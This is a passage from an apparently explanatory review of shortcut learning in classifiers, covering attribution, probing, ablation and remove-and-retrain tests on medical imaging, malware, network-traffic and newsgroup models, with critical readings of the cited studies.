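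Performance often falls at a new hospital for reasons other than metadata. In the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, all six models did somewhat worse on external data. One of them, a fracture detector trained on younger patients, raised many more false alarms on older ones. The eye-screening network was right in only 64.7% of 68 cases at a clinic. Healthy eyes were more common there, in 51% of patients compared with 21% of the original test images. Such differences in patients could also make a network with no metadata shortcut do worse.

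A network can also pass the external test while relying on a shortcut, if the shortcut predicts COVID-19 at both hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals. Differences in how patients were positioned also separated positive from negative images in both of their datasets. Detecting reliance on such a feature would require matching patients on it at the new hospital as well.

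## Looking inside the model with attributions and probes

Researchers can look inside a trained model for shortcuts that an external test does not reveal. They mainly use attribution and probing. Attribution scores how much each part of an input contributes to one output. Probing trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as which scanner was used, from the frozen model's internal activations. The list of activations for one input is called its embedding.

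### Dividing an output among the inputs

In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times its value. In a neural network, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so the calculation is less direct. Integrated gradients, a widely used method, moves from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x in small steps and adds up how strongly the output f responds to each feature on the way:

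contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The contributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in the output.

Suppose an intrusion detector outputs min(1, a + t), where a is 1 for the attacker's address and t is 1 for the afternoon. With a baseline of zero for both, the output for an afternoon attack from that address rises to 1 in the first half of the path from baseline to input, then stays there. Each feature gets a score of 0.5, yet deleting either one would leave the output at 1. Like Shapley values, the scores split credit between redundant features, so they don't predict what happens when one is deleted. They also depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contains the attacker's address, both scores are zero.

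### A tag on horse photographs

The best-known shortcut found by attribution involves pictures of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a model's output backward through its layers to the input pixels. The title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Hans relied on the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

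Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well, but the highest heatmap scores were on the horse and rider for the neural network and in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming their source.

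The researchers then altered the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These alterations, made only at test time, confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested.

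The neural network had its own shortcut, which came from how the researchers prepared the images. They missed it when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye, but found it with a program that groups similar heatmaps. The network accepted only square images, so they had padded the edges of the others. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use this as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the method of padding strongly affected its output.

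### File headers in a malware detector

In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019) applied integrated gradients to MalConv, a neural network that classifies Windows programs as benign or malicious from their raw bytes. A program file starts with headers, which tell Windows how to load it, followed by sections of code and data. The researchers used an empty file as the baseline instead of a file of zeros, because the network gave the file of zeros a 20% chance of being malware.

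In the example Demetrio and colleagues present, the main headers influenced MalConv more than any other part of the file. Even the DOS header, a remnant of an older operating system, had noticeable scores. Windows uses only two values in that header, so the remaining bytes have no effect on what the program does. Demetrio and colleagues conclude that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from the code, but their scores don't fully support this, since the code section also had a large influence.

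The researchers checked the result by changing only unused header bytes, and the network then misclassified most of a small sample of malware. This shows how much the header can influence the network when the values are chosen to mislead it, but the test doesn't measure the header's influence on ordinary files.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they don't already know to look for. Using X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of dogs, they gave the training images of one class a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images it had not assigned to that class. They counted the network as relying on the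 shortcut if more than 85% of these images switched to the class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

Attribution methods could detect a visible signal, such as the tag, in images that contained it, but they were less effective for the blurred background. On images without the signal, the explanations did not reliably distinguish networks that relied on a shortcut from normal ones, as expected, since a heatmap cannot highlight an absent tag. Attributions could also suggest that a normal network depended on a signal it did not use. Similarly, Trustee's surrogate tree singled out three bytes that the VPN classifier turned out not to need.

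Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw attributions, some saw the training images that had most influenced an answer, and some saw scores for named concepts such as stripes. None of these explanations helped participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among participants who had been told, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

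*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. The horse tag partly supports this, since nobody had noticed it in the dataset for almost a decade. But it was in a fifth of the horse pictures, so it also showed up in their heatmaps, and it was easy to recognise. Table columns are even easier to recognise because each has a name. A ranking of columns was enough to make Vela and Pellicer suspicious of a timestamp, whereas a heatmap of compression marks spread across a whole picture might show no recognisable pattern.

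### Encoded but not used

Probes can find properties that have no visible outline. But a network may encode a property without using it, as in an invented network that adds its two internal units and outputs "fracture" if the sum is positive.

| X-ray | Fracture | Scanner | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | B | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
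| 3 | no | A | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | no | B | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A probe that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 identifies the scanner every time, but the network's answer doesn't depend on the scanner. The answer depends on the sum of the two units, and switching scanners raises one by 2 and lowers the other by 2, which leaves the sum the same. Both units carry information about the scanner and both affect the answer, so showing that the network uses a unit doesn't show that it uses the scanner.

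### Camera traces in image encoders

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied 47 image encoders, which are pre-trained networks that turn pictures into embeddings for other tasks. They tested whether the embeddings reveal how an image was processed and whether that information affects predictions. To test the first, they processed images with different settings and trained linear probes to identify the setting. The probes were most accurate on encoders trained to match images with text, such as CLIP. For some of these encoders, accuracy exceeded 80% on each of three properties: JPEG compression (six levels), sharpening (three) and resizing (three).

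A probe might predict the camera from the subject of the picture, so Ramos and colleagues masked the central 95% of each photograph and kept each photographer's pictures on one side of the split. Probes on all the image-text encoders still identified the correct manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

To see whether such traces affect other tasks, the researchers classified pictures by the labels of their nearest neighbours in the embedding. Compression made little difference when it was unrelated to the subject. It mattered much more when the test picture shared its compression level only with pictures of the wrong classes, or only with pictures of the right class. Both arrangements are extreme and require a different training set for each test picture.

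A second test used 730 scenes that the researchers had photographed with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one picture, an encoder had to find the other picture of the same scene. One encoder was nearly perfect when the other candidates came from a different type of camera than the query, but its accuracy fell below 85% when they came from the same type. The encoder had evidently placed some pictures closer together because they came from the same type of camera.

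These tests use distances in the whole embedding, but a trained classifier doesn't have to. In the invented example, X-ray 1 is as far from X-ray 2, which shares its diagnosis, as from X-ray 3, which shares its scanner. A nearest-neighbour search could confuse them, but the network that adds the two units classifies all three correctly. Camera traces in an encoder are therefore a risk for systems built on it, and each system needs to be tested separately.

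### Comparing a probe with the model's decision

For a classifier with a linear final layer, a researcher can compare the weights of that layer with the weights of a probe. If w is the direction in the embedding that most increases the model's confidence in a diagnosis, and v is the direction that most increases a probe's confidence in a scanner, their alignment is

cosine = w·v / (|w||v|).

In the invented example, w is (1, 1) and v is (1, −1), so the cosine is 0.

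*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) applied this measure to fetal ultrasound. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 to classify images as showing the head, abdomen, femur or thorax, then froze it and trained probes on its embeddings. The scanner probe had an AUROC of 0.914, but its weights were barely aligned with those for the body parts. The alignment stayed low even when they trained a network to identify both the body part and the scanner, which raised the AUROC to 0.997.

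They then planted a shortcut by discarding images until most pictures of each body part came from one scanner model. For example, 700 of the 1,000 head images came from the same scanner model. As a control, they built a balanced dataset with 300 images for each combination of body part and scanner model. The alignment stayed near zero for the balanced data and rose for the skewed data, especially in the network trained on both tasks.

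The check shows that the measure responds to a planted correlation, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show which way the dependence runs. Because they repeated the whole analysis on the skewed images, the scanner probe may have learned to recognise body parts instead of the body-part classifier learning to recognise scanners. Testing the classifier on images where scanner and body part were unrelated would distinguish these possibilities.

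Finally, they examined SA-SonoNet, a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix.

| Property | AUROC of the probe | Alignment with the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cervical length | 0.80 | moderate |
| Pixel spacing | 0.95 | moderate |
| Scanner | 0.77 | weak |
| Birth weight | 0.61 | strong |

Cervical length is the standard clinical indicator of the risk, so its alignment is reassuring. The researchers dismiss the birth weight result because the probe could hardly predict birth weight, which makes the direction of the probe's weights meaningless. They conclude that the prediction doesn't depend on how the images were made, but pixel spacing is also a property of the recording. Using pixel spacing may be legitimate, since the network receives it as an input and needs it to convert pixels into real lengths.

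They also overstate the evidence when they say that a low cosine between the probe's weights and the classifier's rules out a shortcut. A probe's weights depend on how noisy each unit is as well as on how much the scanner changes it. Suppose changing the scanner raises two units by 1 each, but the first has ten times the variance of the second. A standard linear probe would then give them weights in the ratio 1 to 10. A classifier with weights of 10 and −1 has a cosine of 0 with this probe, yet its output rises by 9 when the scanner changes. Measuring how the output changes between scanners for comparable patients would avoid this problem.

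### Chest drains and scanners at different depths

Probes can also suggest at which layer of a network a shortcut enters. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) attached 17 linear probes to successive stages of MedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model. They trained the probes to predict disease, not the suspected shortcuts, and compared the probes' confidence across groups of patients. Earlier work on planted shortcuts found that noise spread over a whole image raised confidence in early layers, while a small coloured square raised it in later ones.

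One disease was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A network can learn to recognise the drain and do well on patients who are already being treated. The probes' confidence rose mainly in the later layers, which Pedersen and colleagues consider consistent with a small, localised shortcut such as a drain. In a second dataset, it rose in the early layers, as it might if the probes were using noise from particular scanners.

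The evidence for either shortcut is weak. In the later layers, confidence also rose for patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, so the probes may have been detecting the disease rather than the drain. The final probe's AUROC was only slightly higher for patients with drains (0.840) than for those without (0.812). The drain labels were also unreliable. A program had labelled the healthy lungs, and when the researchers checked five images by eye, three labelled as having no drain did contain one. In the scanner comparison, one manufacturer's group had only four patients with the disease.

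### How header fields change a traffic embedding

Researchers can also change a field and measure how far the embedding moves, instead of reading the field from the embedding. Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues did this with four pre-trained traffic networks in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025). The table gives the cosine similarity between a flow's embeddings before and after the change, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The first row gives the average similarity between different, unaltered flows.

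| Comparison | YaTC | netFound | NetMamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different flows | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Sequence and acknowledgement numbers changed | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| TCP window size changed | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Payload changed | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Changing only a flow's window size made its YaTC embedding less similar to the original than the embeddings of two unrelated flows usually are to each other. netFound's embeddings barely changed. NetMamba's scores for header fields look equally stable, but they are not very informative because its embeddings of any two flows are almost identical by this measure.

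The fourth network, ET-BERT, used only the payload in this experiment, and changing the payload lowered the similarity to 0.48. Beltiukov and colleagues infer that most of these networks depend critically on payloads for their decisions, although they measured embeddings, not decisions. Wickramasinghe and colleagues' results suggest caution, because ET-BERT and YaTC did no better with encrypted payloads than when random bytes replaced them. An embedding can therefore change a lot without affecting performance on the task, if the final classifier does not use the directions of the change.

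### Switching off part of a network

Researchers can test whether a network uses an internal feature by removing it and checking whether the answers change. This internal ablation has the same difficulties as deleting a field from the input. In the two-unit example, unit 1 is higher on average for scanner A, so an experimenter might take it for the scanner unit and set it to zero. The outputs for the four X-rays then become 0, 2, −2 and 0. The network now misses the fracture in X-ray 1, which came from scanner A, because the ablation removed information about the fracture. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the scanner. Replacing both units with their average would remove only the scanner information and leave every answer unchanged.

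*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) found this kind of mixing in networks that detect skin cancer. Nearly half the benign training images contained a coloured patch, while none of the malignant ones did. After training, a ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant cases without a patch but only 37% when the researchers inserted one. For each unit near the output, they measured how much of its heatmap overlapped with the patch. Switching off the units with more than 70% overlap raised recognition of the patched malignant cases from 37% to only 40%.

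Retraining just the final layer on balanced data raised it to 71%, though the average overlap barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The network still encoded the patch, but the new final layer relied on it less. In another test, Le and colleagues removed connections throughout the network that seemed to encode the patch. Accuracy became similar with and without a patch, but recognition of malignant cases without one fell from 57% to 49%, because those connections had also carried information about cancer.

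A sparse autoencoder may separate such mixtures. This small network re-expresses an embedding as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the embedding from them. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) set to zero the 1% of features most strongly correlated with the shortcut, then passed the reconstruction to the unchanged final layer. With 25 labelled skin images from each of four groups, they raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst group from 33.5% to 74.9%.

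The method worked less well for AlexNet, an older image network, on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.2% to 41.2%, while retraining the final layer reached 58.4%. Accuracy also stayed near its improved level until the researchers had muted over 70% of the features. They take this as a sign that the shortcut and core features separate cleanly. It could also mean that many features are redundant, or that reconstructing the embedding alone changes the model's answers. Muting random features, or none, would help distinguish these explanations.

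Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, avoided blank values in part of their experiment by swapping activations between two versions of the same text. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, they inserted an actor's name, using one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. Inserting the name linked to the opposite sentiment into test reviews lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points.

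To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran the model on a review with the planted name, then replaced one component's activations with those from the same review with a neutral name. The largest changes came from a few attention heads, which carry information from one word's position to another. Early layers added information about the name, and these later heads carried it to the position where the model produces its answer. To check this, the researchers transferred only the activations along this route from a review with the "negative" actor into one with a neutral name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 for the actual name. The route therefore accounts for over half the effect on those reviews.

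Switching off the heads reduced the average loss in accuracy from about 30 points to 6, while accuracy with the original actors changed by less than one point. Nearly all the remaining loss was on negative reviews that contained the "positive" actor. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for heads that are switched off. This can happen without retraining, so a small drop after switching off a head may understate how much the intact model used it.

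## When tests of the same field disagree

Two sound tests of the same field can give opposite results. Yu and colleagues ran several tests on the header fields of three public traffic datasets. In one dataset, the destination port looked highly predictive by one measure and almost useless by another. Some of these tests measure the data, some measure the training procedure, and some measure a particular trained model.

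### Three measures of eight header fields

The datasets were CSTNET, ISCX VPN-nonVPN and USTC-TFC, which contains traffic from malware and ordinary applications. For this comparison, Yu and colleagues turned each packet into text, with a token for each field and its value. They trained simple classifiers on these tokens, so the results don't describe the neural networks they tested separately.

They first ranked 22 fields by importance using four methods: mutual information, the weights of a logistic regression, a random forest's importance scores, and the accuracy of a decision tree given only that field. They ran each method with three random seeds. A field's stability is the share of the 12 rankings that put it in the top five. The removal effect is the loss in Macro-F1 after deleting the field and retraining. For the third measure, they trained a classifier on one field alone and compared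 its Macro-F1 under two splits:

split sensitivity = score with packets split at random − score with flows kept whole.

The table gives stability in percent and the other measures in percentage points.

| Field | Stability, CSTNET | Sensitivity, ISCX | Sensitivity, USTC | Removal, CSTNET | Removal, ISCX | Removal, USTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | 91.7 | 13.7 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
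| Destination address | 66.7 | 12.4 | 29.3 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Source port | 0.0 | 43.1 | 22.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Destination port | 0.0 | 48.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| TCP window size | 50.0 | 29.3 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Sequence number | 0.0 | 21.6 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Acknowledgement number | 0.0 | 28.4 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Packet length | 25.0 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

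On CSTNET, the source address was in the top five in 11 of the 12 rankings, and removing it lowered the score by 22.4 points. The destination address was in the top five in eight rankings, but removing it slightly raised the score. Two of the four ranking methods, mutual information and the single-field tree, rate each field separately. A field can therefore rank highly even if other fields contain the same information, but removing it lowers the score only to the extent that the other fields can't replace it.

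On ISCX, a classifier that used only the destination port lost 48.0 points when the train-test split kept each flow's packets together, but removing that port from a classifier that used all the fields lowered its score by only 0.1 points. The 48.0-point drop is probably because the destination port in a server's replies is the user's temporary port, which helps only if the training data includes another packet from the same flow. In packets going to the server, the temporary port is the source port, which is similarly sensitive to the split. Removing the destination port has little effect because sequence numbers and other fields can also identify the flow.

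The results of masking several fields at once support this explanation. When Yu and colleagues masked the IP addresses, ports, hardware addresses and each packet's position in the recording, Macro-F1 on ISCX fell from 68.42% to 60.08% with whole flows kept together. This loss of 8.3 points is larger than the separate losses for IP addresses and ports, which add up to 2.3 points. Some of the difference could come from the hardware addresses and packet positions, which have no separate removal scores.

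Yu and colleagues report stability only for CSTNET and split sensitivity only for the other two datasets, so no field has all three measures on the same data. They also don't say which split they used to measure removal effects, and the choice can change those effects greatly. Split sensitivity is a difference between two scores, so it doesn't show how well a field still predicts the label in new flows. A field whose score falls from 90% to 42% has the same sensitivity as one whose score falls from 50% to 2%.

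### Varying how many addresses the two sides share

Results on CSTNET depend heavily on how the packets are split between training and test sets. When Yu and colleagues kept all packets from each source address in the same set, the classifier with all fields had a Macro-F1 of only 37.58%, and masking fields made little further difference. The source address helped only when the classifier had seen it in training.

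They then varied the proportion of source addresses shared between the training and test data from 0% to 100%, and kept the rest of the procedure fixed. Full sharing raised the linear classifier's accuracy by 33.3 points and ET-BERT's by 32.1. After they masked the addresses, ports and packet positions, the gain was only about 8 points for each model.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two existing splits, which usually differ in several ways. The remaining 8 points could come from other fields that identify the source, or from real similarities between packets from the same server, such as typical sizes. A classifier may legitimately use those similarities if it will monitor that server again.

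In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues varied the number of packets they kept from each flow. With one packet per flow, splitting randomly by packet and splitting by flow gave almost the same score. With all packets, the random split scored 17.8 points higher on ISCX and 4.3 points higher on USTC-TFC. The random split's advantage therefore comes from having packets of the same flow in both the training and test sets.

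### Zeroing and remapping addresses

For the neural networks, Yu and colleagues changed the IP addresses in two ways. Zeroing set every address to zero. Remapping gave each flow its own new addresses, so classifiers could no longer use addresses to link flows from the same machine. They made each change in the test data only, then in both the training and test data with a newly trained network. The table gives Macro-F1 in percent. ET-BERT classified single packets from CSTNET, while YaTC and NetMamba classified the first five packets of flows from USTC-TFC.

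| Network | Change | Original | Changed in test data only | Changed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | Zeroed | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
| ET-BERT | Remapped | 82.4 | 5.4 | 33.0 |
| YaTC | Zeroed | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| YaTC | Remapped | 99.4 | 89.0 | 99.4 |
| NetMamba | Zeroed | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |
| NetMamba | Remapped | 99.4 | 88.2 | 99.2 |

The test-only drop is the sum of two parts, the loss that remains after retraining and the amount that retraining recovers:

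original − test-only = (original − retrained) + (retrained − test-only).

When addresses were zeroed only at test time, ET-BERT's score dropped by 78.1 points. Retraining with zeroed addresses recovered 31.0 of those points, leaving a drop of 47.1. YaTC's score dropped by 11.0 points, and retraining recovered 11.1, slightly more than the whole drop. Yu and colleagues conclude that the drops for YaTC and NetMamba mostly reflect a mismatch between training and test inputs rather than a permanent loss of information. They warn against treating a test-only drop as a measure of how much information a field contributes.

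The warning is right, but the recovery shows only that a new network can do as well without the addresses, not that the original networks ignored them. In the small table of connections, retraining would also fully restore performance even if the first network had relied on the attacker's address alone, because the start time can replace the address.

A block of zeros looks unlike any real address, so it could confuse even a network that made little use of addresses. A remapped address is more realistic, since a new machine would also have an address that the network hadn't seen. If the strangeness of the zeros had caused most of the drop in performance, remapping should have done much less harm. But YaTC lost 10.4 points with remapped addresses and 11.0 with zeros, and NetMamba lost 11.2 and 13.0. The networks therefore probably used familiar addresses for some of their answers, although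 both still classified most flows correctly without them.

Alternatively, any unfamiliar value in those positions may disrupt the networks. An experimenter could test this by swapping addresses the network had seen in training, first between flows of the same class and then between flows of different classes. If only the second swap lowered the score, the cause would be the link between address and label.

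For ET-BERT, most of the performance loss remained after retraining. Yu and colleagues suggest that either the change removed information or the changed packets no longer matched what the network had learned in pre-training. The first explanation fits the results better, because the network scored slightly lower when retrained on remapped addresses than on zeros, even though remapped addresses look more like real ones.

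A full recovery also doesn't mean the new network would work elsewhere. Yu and colleagues ran a separate test of the networks in which all flows started by the same machine went into either the training set or the test set, never both.

| Network | Dataset | Flows split at random | New machines in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | ISCX | 78.3 | 23.2 |
| NetMamba | ISCX | 72.6 | 23.6 |
| YaTC | USTC-TFC | 99.1 | 75.2 |
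| NetMamba | USTC-TFC | 98.7 | 75.4 |

A network can recognise a machine from features other than its address, so a network trained without addresses might also fail on new machines. Testing the retrained networks under this split would show whether removing the addresses helped.

### Headers in newsgroup posts

When removing a field only from the test data causes a drop this large, retraining without the field doesn't always recover the lost performance. The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains about 18,000 posts from 20 online discussion groups, and the task is to identify each post's group. Its standard split puts earlier posts in the training data and later ones in the test data. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives results for four of the groups: atheism, religion, computer graphics and space.

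The classifier was naive Bayes, which counts how often each word occurs in each group. It had a Macro-F1 of 88.2% on the original posts. Stripping the headers, signatures and quoted passages from only the test posts lowered this by 10.9 points to 77.3%, almost the same drop as YaTC's. Stripping them from the training posts as well and retraining recovered none of the loss, with a score of 77.0%.

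The type of classifier is one likely reason. Naive Bayes gives each group a score by adding up evidence from the words:

score of group c = log P(c) + Σ (weight of word w in the post) × log P(w | c).

A naive Bayes classifier estimates P(w | c) from how often word w occurs in group c. Deleting the headers from the training data rescales these estimates but barely changes how the remaining words compare with one another. The classifier therefore can't learn to compensate for the missing headers by making better use of the body of a post, whereas a neural network can, because it adjusts all its weights together. So if naive Bayes doesn't recover its accuracy after retraining, that doesn't prove that the posts contain too little information to replace the headers. According to the scikit-learn documentation, some other classifiers cope better with the stripped posts.

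The drop is also less likely to be due to unfamiliar input than it was with zeroed addresses, because this classifier treats a post as a collection of words, and removing the headers only makes the collection shorter.

The most informative words for the classifier included "edu" and "com" from email addresses, and the names of people who posted often. "Article" was informative because the software of the time introduced quotations with "In article", followed by an identification number and the writer's name. Almost every group also differed in how often certain headers appeared. Splitting by date did not remove these clues, presumably because many of the same people were still posting in the later period.

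However, the stripped text also contained legitimate evidence of the topic. The headers include the subject line, which often states the topic, and the quoted passages are part of the discussion. Removing this evidence may account for some of the 10.9-point drop. Stripping the headers, signatures and quotations separately would help show how much, and stripping every header except the subject line would help even more.

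scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* reports a similar clue for a different linear classifier on the same four groups. Before stripping, "caltech" was among the five most influential words for atheism, partly because it was in the email address of a writer whom others quoted. After stripping, it was no longer in the top five, but the page warns that its automatic filter is far from perfect, so some metadata may remain.

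In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found the same problem by examining individual predictions. They introduced LIME, an attribution method that works with any classifier. To explain how a post was classified, LIME makes many copies with random words deleted and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting the model to a few words. The explanation consists of those words and their coefficients in the linear model.

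Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a support vector machine that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but in their example it based its answer on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. If the two classes were the same size, a rule that used only this word would be right about 72% of the time. This calculation shows how well the word predicts the class in the data, but the evidence that the trained classifier used the word comes from LIME.

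With the headers removed, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead. LIME's explanations revealed this substitution, which a comparison of scores before and after removal would have missed. In another experiment, people without machine learning expertise used the explanations to choose words to delete, which greatly improved how well the newsgroup classifier generalised.

### Retraining on images with missing pixels

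Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced Remove-and-Retrain (ROAR), which uses retraining to judge attribution methods for image classifiers, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaced the highest-ranked ones with the average colour. They trained five new networks on the altered images and averaged their accuracy. If the method had found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after removing random pixels.

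ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than from missing information. In the ROAR test, several common attribution methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

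ROAR retrains the network after removing pixels, so it evaluates a different model from the one that produced the attributions. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, the removed pixels may have been uninformative, or the remaining pixels may have contained the same information.

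The first part of this argument works well for a column in a table. If the original model didn't use the column, it would score just as well without it, so an equally good rule would be available to a model retrained without the column. A clear drop after retraining therefore means that the original model used the column, unless training failed to find such a rule. Removing the source address on CSTNET lowered the score of Yu and colleagues' linear classifier by 22.4 points, so the classifier did use it. The 0.1-point loss for the destination port on ISCX doesn't support the conclusion that the port was unused.

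The argument is weaker for images because grey pixels can disrupt a network even where the original pixels didn't matter. The shape of the removed area also affects how much information is lost. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing random parts of bird photographs.

| Area removed | Scattered pixels | A single rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
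| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither method uses information about the network, but the rectangle would get a far better ROAR score because retrained accuracy is lower. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps produced by real attribution methods, which makes the removed pixels cluster together. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A drop in accuracy after retraining can therefore overstate how well an attribution method describes a network.

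Hooker and colleagues also defended retraining with a simulation, but the simulation shows a drawback of the method too. Only four of the 16 columns in each example contained any information about the label. When the researchers removed the other 12 first, a fixed linear model quickly lost accuracy, but a retrained one lost none. They consider the fixed model's drop misleading because those columns were uninformative.

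All 16 columns, however, contained the same random disturbance in different amounts. A model can use an uninformative column to cancel the disturbance in an informative one. For example, if one column is "signal plus noise" and another is "noise", subtracting the second from the first leaves the signal. The second column predicts nothing alone, but a model that performs this subtraction depends on it. The fixed model had probably learned a similar subtraction. After retraining, the new model could cancel the disturbance by comparing the four informative columns. If so, both results were correct but differed because the test-only drop measured what the first model used, while retraining measured what the task required.

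### Equally accurate models can use different fields

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, distinguish the reliance of a model from that of a training procedure. They define a model's reliance on a field as

model reliance = error with the field's values switched between examples ÷ original error.

A model reliance of 1 means that switching the field's values between examples doesn't change the model's error, and 2 means that it doubles the error. The measure is close to permutation importance, but it averages over all pairs of examples instead of using a single random shuffle. Fisher and colleagues use the term algorithm reliance for a comparison between a model and another trained without the field. Because that number depends on two models, it doesn't describe how much either of them uses the field.

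Suppose half of the flows in a dataset are attacks. The source address and the time of day each take one of two values, and each indicates the correct label for 95% of the flows. One model uses only the address, and another uses only the time.

| | Address model | Time model |
|---|---|---|
| Original error | 5% | 5% |
| Error with addresses switched | 50% | 5% |
| Error with times switched | 5% | 50% |
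| Reliance on the address | 10 | 1 |
| Reliance on the time | 1 | 10 |

Both models have the same accuracy, but they will fail on different networks. Retraining either one without the address would produce the time model, so the removal effect of the address would be zero for both.

Fisher and colleagues call the set of all models that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses describe the same event differently. Model class reliance is their term for the range between the lowest and highest reliance on a field in this set. In the example, the range for the address extends at least from 1 to 10. If the lowest value were high, every good model would rely heavily on the field. An experimenter could delete the field from any of these models with little loss of performance if the highest value were low.

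They used this range to study COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, so they examined models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and proxies for them were probably not the main factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their models relied on those factors as much as COMPAS did.

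Fisher and colleagues left open how to calculate the range for neural networks. A researcher can train several networks with different random seeds and measure the reliance of each, but this finds only part of the range. The networks may all learn the same easily extracted feature, even though other networks could do as well without it. Training some of them without the suspected field, as Yu and colleagues did, widens the search. Their original YaTC network scored 99.4%, and the one retrained on zeroed addresses, which could not have learned to use the addresses, scored 99.5%.

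The choice between a ratio and a difference can also change which model appears more reliant on a field. If error is the distance from a perfect Macro-F1, remapping the test addresses raised YaTC's error from 0.6 to 11.0 points and ET-BERT's from 17.6 to 94.6. YaTC appears more reliant on addresses by the ratio, since its error grew about 18 times compared with about 5 times for ET-BERT, but ET-BERT appears more reliant by the difference, since it lost 77.0 points compared with 10.4. The ratio is very sensitive to small errors in the original score, so the difference is easier to interpret for models that are nearly perfect.

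### The dispute over destination ports

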